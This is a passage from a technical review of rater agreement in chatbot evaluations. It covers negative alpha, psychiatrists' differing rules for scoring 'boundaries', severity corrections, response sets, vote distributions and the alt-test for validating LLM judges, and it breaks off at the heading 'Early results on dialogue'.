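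Suppose that three raters score a large number of replies, and one gives every reply a 4, another gives every reply a 3 and the last gives every reply a 2. They never rank two replies in opposite orders, because none of them ranks the replies at all. Treating the scores as unordered labels, every pair of raters disagrees on every reply, so observed disagreement is 1. Each score makes up a third of the total, so two scores drawn at random differ two thirds of the time:

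alpha = 1 − 1 / (2/3) = −0.5

Squared distances give the same result. The distances on each reply are 1, 1 and 4, which average 2, and the average expected by chance is 4/3, so alpha is 1 − 2 / (4/3) = −0.5. This is the lowest alpha three raters can have when there are many items.

Alpha can even be negative when raters rank the replies identically. Suppose that half of the replies are good and half are weaker:

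| Replies | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good half | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Weaker half | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The average squared distance between scores for the same reply is still 2. Two scores drawn at random from the whole table have an average squared distance of 1.83, so alpha is 1 − 2 / 1.83, or −0.09. Alpha is negative because the three raters' scores for the same reply are further apart on average than random scores, even though the raters agree about which replies are better. The ICC for absolute agreement is 0.20, and the ICC for consistency is 1.

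The psychiatrists' scores for boundaries also have a negative alpha and a positive ICC. The ICC is 0.087, with an interval of 0.051 to 0.123. Setting aside their different averages, the psychiatrists tended slightly to agree about which replies were better, and C did not rank the replies in the opposite order from A.

By a rough calculation, differences in severity, meaning a rater's general tendency to score high or low, account for about 60–70% of all the variation in scores. The three psychiatrists' averages have a variance of 0.82. The published counts imply that the variance between replies was about 0.5 for A's scores and 0.2 for C's. B's counts are not published, but any plausible variance for B gives a share in that range. Without the differences in severity, the ICC would be roughly 0.2 to 0.3, which is still poor but no worse than for the other criteria.

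Jafari and colleagues also report that C gave a 2 to 163 (96%) of the 170 replies that A scored 4. This is only weak evidence that the two raters directly opposed each other, because C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies and would be expected to give it to about 157 of any 170.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives systematic disagreement and sampling error as the two reasons why alpha may fall outside its normal range of 0 to 1. The interval for boundaries rules out sampling error as the explanation. Alpha is also negative for empathy and the two harm criteria, but their intervals include zero, so there is no good evidence that agreement on those three was worse than chance.

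As with rare safety labels, close agreement can also produce a negative coefficient. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how far chatbots recognized that a user was becoming delusional. Alpha was nominally negative for the four chatbots that never got beyond the first stage, even though raters agreed most on these. Readers should therefore check each rater's average and the spread of the scores before interpreting a negative alpha.

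### Three ideas of good practice

After the scoring, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A, who specializes in children and adolescents, first considered whether a reply could hurt someone. A reply that avoided harm usually scored well even if it offered little else.

B, who treats adults, cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. B thought a safe reply could still fail if it was so cold that the person closed the chat and never tried again.

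C, who treats both children and adults, emphasized culture and circumstances. C thought a chatbot should be open about its limits because it lacks information about how isolated its users are or what help they can reach. C gave high scores for boundaries only when a reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised that so few did. A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

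The interviews explain the boundaries scores well, because the rule C described matches those scores. They are weaker evidence about the other criteria. The researchers used the interviews to explain patterns they had already found, so some of the reasons the psychiatrists gave may be rationalizations. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so the study cannot separate a culturally informed approach to psychiatry from C's personal habits. Nobody scored the same reply twice, so the study also cannot show how consistent each psychiatrist was.

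Scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90 for B, 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C, and Jafari and colleagues infer that the psychiatrists had different ideas of how the criteria relate. This evidence is also weaker than it looks, because C gave nearly every reply the same score for boundaries, which left little variation for C's empathy scores to correlate with.

The psychiatrists doubted that a reply has one correct score. They had to imagine who would receive it, and the effects of a reassuring answer may not appear for months or years. B said there is no objective test for a good response.

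### The argument against averaging

Jafari and colleagues argue that the average of the three psychiatrists' scores represents no expert's view. Suppose a reply refers the user to a doctor but doesn't mention that it comes from an AI, and A and B give it a 4 and C gives it a 2. The average is 3.33, which is closest to a 3 in the rubric. A 3 means that the reply has a partial disclaimer but is still a little too directive. None of the psychiatrists judged the reply that way, and the description doesn't fit it.

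They therefore call averaging a policy choice. Requiring constant disclaimers may drive away users who have no other support, but without any disclaimers some users may mistake a chatbot for a professional. A developer who averages the scores accepts a compromise between these risks without deciding whether it is a good one.

The objection is strongest when a developer uses the average to pass or fail replies. With a threshold of 3.5, the reply above fails, although two of the three psychiatrists approved of it. The objection is weaker when the developer only wants to rank replies. C, who insisted on a disclaimer, gave almost every reply the same score, so the average ranks them nearly as A and B would. A compromise score can also be useful even if none of the raters would have chosen it, as with marks from a committee of examiners.

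Other ways of combining the scores also have drawbacks. The median of 4, 4 and 2 is 4, so C's score has no effect. Researchers can also discard disputed items. *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated hospital for testing models on psychiatric cases, had three experts rate each sample and kept only the samples with unanimous ratings. On boundaries, this rule would have kept at most 28 of Jafari's 360 replies, because C gave the other 332 a 2 and A never gave that score.

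### More training and narrower criteria

The psychiatrists may have needed more practice. They had ninety minutes for eight criteria, or about 11 minutes each, and other teams have trained their raters much more. The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study, who reached an alpha of 0.77, had several rounds of training. *ADAPTS* (2026), a study of automated ratings of psychiatric interviews, had human raters train to an ICC of at least 0.8 before they began, then held weekly checks to prevent drift. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests health chatbots, clinicians initially scored too high and then overcorrected. After the researchers added guides and concrete examples, only two major disagreements remained in the final round of practice.

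Jafari and colleagues doubt this would have helped. They argue that long discussion may produce conformity instead of independent judgements, that one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible position, and that there may be no correct answer to find. But they acknowledge that further calibration might have resolved some of the differences.

Their objections are persuasive if the ratings are supposed to show what psychiatrists think. But a developer can also require its chatbot to identify itself as an AI and ask raters to check whether it does. Psychiatrists who disagree with that policy can still apply it consistently. High agreement would then show that the chatbot follows the policy, without showing that the policy is right.

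Narrower criteria would make this easier. Part of the disagreement on boundaries probably came from the rubric, which describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans". A 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a referral where needed. A reply that gives a referral but no disclaimer or diagnosis fits neither description. C seems to have scored such replies by the disclaimer and A by the referral. Jafari and colleagues see "irreducible normative conflict" in this criterion, but their rubric made the conflict worse by combining several questions in one score.

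Raters could answer separate questions about whether the reply says that it comes from an AI, whether it recommends professional help and whether it makes a diagnosis. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of criteria. On some, such as whether a medical note kept an emergency instruction, disagreement signals a mistake to correct. On others, such as whether the note is complete enough, clinicians may disagree for good reasons, and researchers should keep a record of the disagreement. The three questions about boundaries belong mostly to the first kind, while the question of whether a reply without a disclaimer is acceptable belongs to the second.

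Even narrow criteria do not guarantee agreement. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers, using 22 criteria refined with clinicians over 11 rounds. Ten clinicians then reviewed 30 conversations, three per conversation, with two rounds of calibration. The clinicians' alpha was only 0.55. They found it hard to separate partial from complete failures, and they differed over when a chatbot should ask about risk and when asking might introduce new worries.

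That alpha is not comparable with Jafari's, because clinicians could also answer that a criterion did not apply, and most disagreements were about whether a criterion applied. Mock and colleagues, citing Jafari and colleagues, attribute the remaining differences to the clinicians' values and assumptions, but report no interviews that would test this explanation.

### Correcting for severity

Researchers can also leave the raters as they are and correct their scores afterwards. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, borrow a method from educational testing called the many-facet Rasch model. For two neighbouring scores, k and k − 1, it estimates:

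log(probability of k / probability of k − 1) = quality − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for k

A strict rater needs a better reply before giving the higher score. The thresholds between scores can also differ by rater, which allows for people who avoid the ends of the scale. The model estimates strictness, thresholds and reply quality together, so raters must score enough of the same replies to connect their scores.

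Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied it to ratings that 15 people gave to news summaries. Some raters were consistently lenient or strict, and one tended to stay in the middle of the scale. Correcting for these habits changed the ranking of the summarization systems. Many summaries had only one rater, so a system could do badly because that rater was strict.

All three psychiatrists scored every reply in Jafari's crossed design, so correcting for each psychiatrist's severity would shift the scores on a criterion without changing the order of the replies. The model would also need a separate severity value for C on each criterion, because C scored about 1.5 points lower than the average of A and B on boundaries but 0.6 points higher on the harm criteria. Even then, the rough estimate of 0.2 to 0.3 suggests that agreement on boundaries would remain poor.

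How much a correction helps depends on the data. In the study of delusions, one of the four raters gave the main outcome an average score of 2.47, compared with 2.09 to 2.21 for the others. Weighted kappa was about 0.69 between this rater and the other three, and 0.91 to 0.95 among those three. A correction, or simply taking the median, removes most of this rater's effect on the final scores.

Removing outlying raters barely reduced disagreement in *HealthBench*, a large test of medical chatbots. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, from 22.5%.

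The criterion explained another 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute this to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to inconsistency within the same physician. However, their model has no separate term for real differences in quality between the replies, so the unexplained share includes these too, and the part due to disagreement must be smaller. They also found that physicians disagreed more when a case lacked information or was ambiguously worded, but not when the medical question was uncertain. This suggests that better test cases could remove some disagreement that looks like a conflict of professional opinion.

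The contrast between 2.4% in *HealthBench* and more than half on boundaries also shows how much results can depend on having only three raters. On a panel of three, one psychiatrist's unusual rule affects a third of the scores. Jafari and colleagues accept that three US-trained psychiatrists cannot represent their profession, and they present the study as proof that such disagreement can occur rather than as an estimate of how common it is.

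The statistics support this caution. The three psychiatrists' average scores for boundaries have a standard deviation of 0.9 points. If the three were a random sample from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation among psychiatrists in general would run from about 0.5 to more than a five-point scale allows. The published intervals for the ICCs are narrow and, like those for VERA-MH, do not seem to include this uncertainty.

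### What pairwise judgements would change

If the psychiatrists had compared replies in pairs, differences in severity would largely have stopped affecting the results. A rater who scores two replies 5 and 4 and a rater who scores them 3 and 2 would both choose the first. Severity could still affect ties, since some raters need a larger difference before they pick a winner.

Pairwise choices might also reveal preferences that the scale did not capture. For two of the 360 replies picked at random, there is an 85% chance that C gave both a 2 for boundaries. C may have thought one was better, but the scores do not show it.

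Even if the psychiatrists compared pairs of replies, they would still disagree about what matters most. Suppose one reply is warm and specific but never mentions that it comes from an AI, while another is rather cold and begins with a clear disclaimer. Judging by their interviews, B would probably choose the first and C might well choose the second. Adjusting for severity would not make them agree, because neither is being stricter. Asking only about boundaries would not always settle it either. If one reply had a referral but no disclaimer and the other had a disclaimer but no referral, A and C would still look for different things.

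Jafari and colleagues warn that reward models, which developers train on human preferences and then use to improve chatbots, would learn the habits of individual raters. But these models usually learn from comparisons, and the psychiatrists only gave scores. Comparisons would remove much of the disagreement on boundaries, because it came from some psychiatrists scoring more severely than others. The warning applies only to the disagreement that would remain, which the study did not measure.

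### What a judge would learn from the average

Suppose a developer trains an LLM judge to predict the psychiatrists' average score for boundaries. A and B average 3.68, and adding C lowers this to 3.16. Because C gave nearly every reply the same score, the judge would learn roughly how A and B rank the replies and then subtract about half a point. It would probably learn little about what C cared about.

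Such a judge could match the average very closely, even though A would find it too harsh and C would find that it overlooked missing disclaimers. The developer might still describe it as reaching expert level on boundaries. An average is easier to match than a single expert, and matching it closely does not show that the experts share a standard.

Scoring a judge against one expert makes the standard clearer, but the result then depends on which expert is chosen. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians labelled the same 50 chatbot replies. One considered 52% of the replies appropriate and the other 70%. The LLM judges were clearly too lenient by the first clinician's standard, but the evidence of leniency was weaker by the second's.

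It can still be reasonable to build a judge around one person's standard if the developer discloses this. *aipsy-judge* (2026) describes a small model trained on targets that one psychologist helped correct. The paper calls these targets engineered rather than ground truth, and notes that the judge's advantage over other models follows from how the targets were constructed.

With ratings from three psychiatrists, a developer can report the judge's agreement with each one separately. For boundaries, this would show whether the judge's ratings fit A's rule, C's rule or neither, which can't be seen from its agreement with the psychiatrists' average rating. Someone still has to decide which rule the chatbot should follow, and Jafari and colleagues note that patients and carers, as well as psychiatrists, may have views on that.

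## Conversations on which the human raters split

The psychiatrists in Jafari's study disagreed largely because each applied their own rule to every reply. Other disagreements arise from particular conversations. For example, raters who agree about most replies may split over one in which a chatbot partly retracts an earlier statement. LLM judges also tend to agree less with human raters on such items, so a judge's overall agreement depends on how many of them the sample contains.

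### Five raters per reply

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) introduced UPHELD, a collection of dialogues by professional script writers about everyday tasks such as choosing a phone or following a recipe. The researchers, who work for the freelance marketplace Upwork, cut each dialogue off at every turn and had language models write the next one. Five raters then compared each of about 30,700 candidate replies with the script writer's own. They rated similarity of content from 1 to 5 and similarity of style on a three-level scale, and decided whether the candidate was a reasonable way to continue.

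The raters' average kappa was 0.33, and all five gave the same score on about 25% of the items. Subasic and colleagues grouped the items by how many raters gave the most common score, which they call the winning score, and measured how well an LLM judge matched it:

| Raters who gave the winning score | "Human" | Judge, 1–5 | Judge, 1–5, with explanation | Judge, yes/no | Judge, yes/no, with explanation |
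|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five (plurality) | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.755 | 0.72 |
| Three or four (majority) | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| All five | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

In the 1–5 columns, the judge scored how far the candidate conveyed the same information as the script writer's reply, while in the yes/no columns it judged only whether the information was the same. The paper does not explain how the researchers converted a winning score such as 3 into a yes or a no. The yes/no figures are higher partly because matches by chance are more likely with two labels. The last column may also measure something else, since in the published prompt for that version the judge is asked whether the reply seems natural and human.

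The paper does not define the "Human" column either. It is probably the average share of raters who gave the winning score, which would be between 0.6 and 0.8 for a majority and 1 for a unanimous panel. Two out of five raters would give 0.40, not 0.47, but some replies had fewer than five ratings, and two out of four is 0.50.

On the 1–5 scale, the judge's match rate rose from 0.34 on items with a plurality to 0.63 on unanimous items. Nearly all of the increase was between majority and unanimous items. Even when five people independently gave the same score, the judge gave a different one more than a third of the time. The table does not show how far apart the scores usually were in these cases.

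Subasic and colleagues conclude that disagreement between people is a valid measure of how difficult an item is. But part of the increase is probably due to which items were in the unanimous group. The researchers had included random replies and close paraphrases of the script writer's reply as controls, and raters agreed most on these. A judge needs little skill to give a random reply a 1 and a paraphrase a 5. ROUGE-L, an old metric based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share, also improved. Its correlation with the human content scores was 0.33 on all items and 0.68 on unanimous ones.

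Some splits also came from the instructions. In one dialogue, a user asks how to check whether a printer is the default. The script writer's reply names the menus on Windows and Mac, and the candidate reply names them too but adds several more steps. The instructions told raters to give such a reply "at most a 3". One rater gave it a 3, but a 2 would also have followed the instructions.

UPHELD is also an unusual test for an LLM judge because raters mostly judged how similar a reply was to another reply, not how good it was. A standard measure of similarity in meaning correlated with the content scores at 0.58, compared with 0.26 for the judge with 1–5 scores and 0.40 with yes/no answers. The judge's correlations were between 0.00 and 0.13 on whether a reply was reasonable, which is closer to quality, but raters accepted more than 80% of every model's replies as reasonable, so there were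 few bad ones to detect.

### When both experts agree and the judge does not

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines what chatbots do when a user disputes an answer. For example, a user asks for the capital of the UK, is told "London" and objects that this is completely false. The researchers collected 32,340 replies to such challenges from 14 models, and an LLM judge (Llama 3.3 70B) labelled each reply on four questions. An expert labelled 320 of them, and a second expert independently labelled 100 of those 320.

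| Question | Kappa, two experts | Kappa, judge and first expert |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot maintain, modify, abandon or replace its claim? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Did it rely on its own authority, refer to someone else's or yield to the user? | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Did it validate the user, stay neutral or push back? | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| What kind of support did it give for its answer? | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The judge did worst on what happened to the claim, where its kappa was almost the same as the kappa between the two experts. Alnasser and colleagues infer that much of the difficulty comes from the fine distinctions between labels, for the judge and the experts alike. One chatbot, told that its date for the fall of the Berlin Wall was wrong, replied that the wall had been opened on that date and did not exactly "fall". The label was "modified", but "maintained" would also be reasonable because the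 date stayed the same. When the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", the experts' kappa rose to 0.67.

This explanation is less convincing for the items on which both experts agreed. On those items, the judge matched the experts 84–96% of the time on the other questions but only 44.9% of the time on the claim. The experts had independently chosen the same label for the claim in 69 of the 100 replies, and the judge matched them on 31 and differed on 38. Merging "maintained" and "modified" into one label raised the judge's agreement with the experts to 85.2%. This suggests that the judge mostly recognized whether the chatbot had kept its claim but distinguished "maintained" from "modified" differently than the experts did.

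An LLM judge can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still get many of their clearest cases wrong. Comparing kappas of 0.52 and 0.54 cannot show this, because kappa depends on how often two parties agree, not on which items they agree on.

The 44.9% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data, though. The judge agreed with the first expert about the claim on 227 of all 320 replies (70.9%). On the 100 shared replies, it can have matched that expert on at most 62 (the 31 matches above plus all 31 replies on which the experts differed), so it must have matched at least 165 of the other 220, or 75%. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large between two random parts of one sample, and the real gap is probably larger. The published figure may be wrong, which makes it a poor estimate of the judge's accuracy but still a good reason to re-examine those 38 replies.

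### What three votes reveal about one item

Researchers often call an item clear if the panel was unanimous and contested if it split. With three raters, this is unreliable. If a share p of all qualified experts would choose A and the rest would choose B, three experts picked at random are unanimous with probability p³ + (1 − p)³:

| Experts who would choose A | Three agree | Three split |
|---|---|---|
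| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 60% | 28% | 72% |
| 70% | 37% | 63% |
| 80% | 52% | 48% |
| 90% | 73% | 27% |
| 95% | 86% | 14% |

If 70% of experts would choose A, three experts picked at random will still all choose the same label 37% of the time. If 90% would choose A, three experts will still split 27% of the time. After a two-to-one vote, the 95% interval for the share of experts who would choose the winning label runs from 9% to 99%, so the vote is compatible with almost any level of support. After a unanimous vote, the interval runs from 29% to 100%.

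This affects studies that report a judge's results on "unanimous items only". Suppose a test has 500 clear pairs of conversations, on which 95% of experts would make the same choice, and 500 contested pairs, on which 60% would. Suppose also that a judge always makes the majority choice on the clear pairs and chooses at random on the contested ones.

| Items used | Contested items among them | Judge's match with the panel |
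|---|---|---|
| All items, majority of three | 50% | 75% |
| Items with three unanimous raters | 25% | 88% |
| Items with five unanimous raters | 10% | 95% |

The judge is the same in every row. Restricting the test to unanimous items raises the judge's result by 13 points with three raters and by 20 with five, because a larger panel filters out more of the contested items. With three raters, a quarter of the unanimous items are still contested. Results on unanimous items from UPHELD, which had five raters, and from Alnasser's study, which had two, would therefore not be comparable even if the studies covered the same subject.

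Results on unanimous items are still useful for finding a judge's worst mistakes, because a judge is more likely to be wrong when it contradicts a unanimous panel than when it contradicts a divided one. As with dropped ties, though, readers also need to know how many items the researchers excluded and how the judge did on them.

### When more than one rating is acceptable

In the printer example, a single rater could have accepted either of two scores. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Most studies use forced choice, in which a rater who finds two labels acceptable must still pick one. Guerdan and colleagues recommend instead asking the rater to mark every reasonable label, which gives a "response set".

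Forcing raters to choose one answer can make an LLM judge look worse than it is. Suppose experts and two LLM judges assess whether a reply dismisses the user's feelings. Some experts find both "yes" and "no" acceptable, but say "no" three times out of four when they have to choose. Each judge is run many times to measure how often it gives each answer.

| | Accept only "yes" | Accept both | Accept only "no" | Say "yes" when forced | Accept "yes" |
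|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Judge 1 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Judge 2 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Judge 1 finds the same answers acceptable as the experts do, but says "yes" whenever both "yes" and "no" are acceptable. With forced choice, it appears to be 30 points off, while Judge 2 appears perfect. If a developer wants to review every reply that at least 60% of experts could reasonably call dismissive, Judge 1 will correctly select this reply and Judge 2 will miss it.

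Collecting more forced choices does not solve the problem. In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan and colleagues proved that, even if raters make no mistakes, forced choices cannot reveal which sets of labels they would accept unless the options cover every such set. For a yes-or-no question, that means adding a "maybe" option for raters who find both answers reasonable.

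They then simulated raters and judges to see which methods select a good judge. Raising the number of ratings per item from one to three helped more than any other change they tested. One rating per item with an option such as "maybe" worked as well as three ratings without that option. Agreement with the majority label was a poor way to choose a judge when people and judges resolved their doubts in opposite directions, as the experts and Judge 1 do above. Raters' careless mistakes mattered less because they affect the results for every judge in much the same way.

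The earlier version also includes a test with real ratings, on toxic online comments rather than dialogues. Raters could label a comment very toxic, toxic, or "not toxic or hard to say". Nobody had asked the raters who chose the last label whether they would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried several assumptions. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label, and measured how often each of five judges made the same decision. These are the results for two of them:

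| Assumed share of "not toxic or hard to say" raters who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Scoring against the majority label always selected Claude Sonnet 3.5. That was the best choice up to 20%, but at 30% Mistral Small did much better, scoring 0.84 to Claude's 0.55. Claude's score is about 34% lower, which matches the abstract's statement that the usual method can select a judge that performs 34% worse. That figure therefore depends on an assumption about what raters would have said.

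A judge that calls nearly every comment toxic could also produce Mistral Small's results. Its match would then equal the share of comments that count as toxic, which grows with the assumed percentage. At 40%, nearly every comment would count as toxic, so such a judge would match almost perfectly. The test is therefore weak evidence that Mistral Small judges toxicity well, though it does give good reason to think that the choice of judge can depend on something researchers did not measure.

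The published version extends the experiments to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, the judge selected through standard validation performed 31% worse than the one selected with response sets.

### Scoring against the majority or against the votes

Even without response sets, researchers can keep the distribution of the panel's votes instead of reducing it to a majority label. Suppose that two judges estimate what share of experts would choose A:

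| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who would choose A | 95% | 55% |
| Judge 1's estimate | 95% | 95% |
| Judge 2's estimate | 95% | 45% |

If a researcher converts each estimate into a choice and scores it against the majority of all experts, Judge 1 is right on both pairs and Judge 2 on only one. But on the second pair, Judge 2's estimate is off by 10 points and Judge 1's by 40. Judge 2's average squared error is therefore 0.005 and Judge 1's is 0.08, so Judge 2 ranks higher when scored against the distribution. Guerdan and colleagues proved that such reversals are possible for any two measures unless an improvement on one always means an improvement on the other.

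The majority label is adequate when a developer needs a single decision and a mistake on a close case does little harm. The distribution is better when the developer wants to know which conversations would divide experts, for example to send them to a person. It also depends less on which raters happen to be on the panel. On the second pair, a panel of three would have a majority for B 43% of the time, and Judge 2 would then be scored as right and Judge 1 as wrong.

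Three votes give only a rough picture of a distribution, because the share for A can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If 70% of experts would choose A, the share on a panel of three typically misses by about 26 points. The error is harmless for comparing judges over many items, however. If the votes are independent and p is the share of all experts who would choose A, then on average:

squared error against three votes = squared error against all experts + p(1 − p) / 3

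For p = 0.7, the last term is 0.07. A judge that estimates 70% will have an average squared error of 0.07 instead of 0, and one that estimates 100% will have 0.16 instead of 0.09. The extra error is the same for both judges, so it doesn't change their ranking. Two experts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so researchers can also remove the extra error by subtracting one sixth of the share of rater pairs that disagree.

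Three votes per conversation are enough to estimate averages over many conversations, such as how often experts disagree or which of two judges better predicts their votes, but too few to reliably identify which conversations are contested. If the same three people rate everything, the averages describe only those three people.

The judge must also produce a distribution. Guerdan and colleagues obtained one by running each judge repeatedly. But the judges in VERA-MH gave almost the same ratings across five runs, so a judge may give the same answer every time on a conversation that divides experts. A researcher could instead ask the judge to estimate how many experts out of 100 would choose A, and compare the estimates with the experts' votes.

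### More items or more raters per item

A team that can afford 900 votes could collect one vote on each of 900 conversations, three on 300 or ten on 90. Suppose that a judge agrees with a randomly chosen expert 70% of the time on average, and that this rate varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.3. The choice then has these effects:

| Design | Margin of error for the judge's average agreement | Typical error in the vote share on one conversation, if 70% of experts would choose A |
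|---|---|---|
| 900 conversations, one vote each | ±3.0 points | 46 points |
| 300 conversations, three votes each | ±4.1 points | 26 points |
| 90 conversations, ten votes each | ±6.6 points | 14 points |

Rating more conversations makes the average more precise, while collecting more votes per conversation gives more information about each one. Recent studies recommend different balances between the two mainly because their aims differ. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used conversations labelled for emotion to test how well a few known votes predict how a panel will vote. Spreading a fixed budget over more items did better than concentrating it on fewer in all 15 budget settings, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

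Extra votes on the same item still helped, but the second reduced prediction error only about a third as much as the first. The study measured this error in nats, and the error is larger when a forecast gave less probability to what actually happened. In IEMOCAP, one of the three collections, the first extra vote reduced the error by 0.583 nats and the second by 0.221. The reductions were 0.578 and 0.184 in M3ED, and 0.180 and 0.069 in EmoWOZ.

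Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* says that testing whether a model matches the majority vote generally calls for more items, while capturing the range of human opinion requires more raters per item. About 1,000 ratings can be enough if researchers balance the number of items and raters per item well. The Decoder reports that the underlying study, conducted with the Rochester Institute of Technology, found the usual three to five raters per item insufficient and recommended at least ten.

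Ten raters per item may be too few when raters have consistent habits. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) looked for the number of raters per item that made comparisons between models most reproducible. Accounting for how each rater behaved across items raised that number from 40 to 100 for DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations rated for safety, and from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset.

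Few teams could find 100 clinicians, and the number comes from comparing models rather than validating a judge. A more realistic design would use the same 900 votes to get three on each of 200 conversations and ten on each of another 30 chosen at random. Under the assumptions above, the margin for the judge's average agreement would be ±4.6 points, compared with ±4.1 for three votes on each of 300 conversations. But the 30 conversations with ten votes would give a much better indication of how often experts are really divided, and of whether the judge's mistakes are concentrated on those cases.

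## Testing whether a judge can take the place of one rater

A team comparing an LLM judge with three experts may find that the judge agrees with an expert 77% of the time and that experts agree with each other 80% of the time. Before giving the judge an expert's work, the team needs to check whether the difference could be due to chance and decide how large a difference would matter. Two recent tests turn the comparison into a decision to accept or reject the judge.

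Both are non-inferiority tests, which medical researchers use to check that a cheaper treatment is not much worse than the standard one. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest loss they would accept. The judge passes only if the data show that its shortfall is smaller than the margin, so too little data counts against the judge. With an ordinary significance test, too little data would help a poor judge, because the test would find no clear difference between judge and rater.

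### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues leave out each rater in turn. On every item, they count how many of the remaining raters gave the same label as the judge, and how many gave the same label as the left-out rater. Whichever of the two matches more of them wins the item. Suppose three raters vote A, A and B on a pair of conversations, and the judge answers A:

| Left out | Remaining votes | Judge matches | Left-out rater matches | Result |
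|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 (A) | A, B | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Tie |
| Rater 2 (A) | A, B | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Tie |
| Rater 3 (B) | A, A | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Judge wins |

If the judge had answered B, it would have tied with all three raters. With two labels and three raters, a judge can lose only when it disagrees with a unanimous panel, and it then loses to all three raters. It can win only against a rater who disagrees with the other two.

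For each rater, the researchers subtract the judge's share of items won from the rater's. The judge beats the rater if a t-test shows that this difference is smaller than a set margin. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The margin is larger for experts because replacing them saves more money and effort.

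Testing the judge against each of the three raters gives it three chances to pass by luck. The researchers therefore apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which lowers the usual 0.05 threshold for p-values. If all three p-values are at most 0.027, the judge beats all three raters. Otherwise, it beats two if the second-smallest p-value is at most 0.018, or one if the smallest is at most 0.009.

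The winning rate is the share of raters that the judge beats. With three raters, it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A judge passes at 0.5 or above, so it must beat at least two of the three.

Suppose three experts judge 100 pairs of conversations and choose A or B. They are unanimous on 70 pairs, and each is the lone dissenter on ten. The judge contradicts the unanimous panel on ten pairs and sides with the majority on seven of each expert's ten dissents. Each expert therefore agrees with both other experts on ten pairs where the judge does not, and the judge agrees with both of them on seven pairs where the expert does not. The gap is 0.03 in the expert's favor, with a standard error of 0.041.

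With the expert margin of 0.2, each p-value is far below 0.001, and the winning rate is 1. With a margin of 0.1, each p-value is 0.047, which is below 0.05 but above 0.027, so the judge beats none of the raters and the winning rate is 0.

### What the margin lets through

With two labels and three raters, the average gap equals the raters' agreement with each other minus the judge's average agreement with a rater. In the example, this is 80% minus 77%, or 3 percentage points. In this case, the alternative annotator test, or alt-test, formalizes the fair comparison described for the tutoring dialogues and adds a margin.

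A margin of 0.2 is generous. If the judge had contradicted the unanimous experts on 17 pairs (almost a quarter of the pairs on which they all agreed) instead of ten, it would have agreed with a typical expert only 70% of the time. It would still have beaten all three experts, with p-values of 0.02.

Calderon and colleagues accept any margin a researcher can justify, considering factors such as the consequences of mistakes. The margin largely determines the result. In their experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with a margin above 0.3, and nearly every model failed with a margin below 0.05.

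Rare labels cause another serious problem for safety criteria. Suppose three clinicians unanimously call 95 conversations safe and five harmful. A judge that calls all 100 safe ties on 95 and loses on five. The gap is 0.05, so the judge passes easily even though it missed every harmful conversation.

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and propose giving each label equal total weight. The gap in the example would then be 0.5, and the judge would fail. In their data, experts gave 89% of news summaries the top score for consistency. The small model Mistral-7B passed the test on that criterion, apparently because it gave the top score about as often as the experts did.

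For numerical scores, whichever of the judge and the left-out rater is closer to the remaining raters' scores wins the item. This favours compromise scores. If three psychiatrists give a reply 4, 4 and 2, a judge that gives it 3 wins against all three, because whichever psychiatrist the researchers leave out, the judge's score is closer to the other two.

### Early results on dialogue

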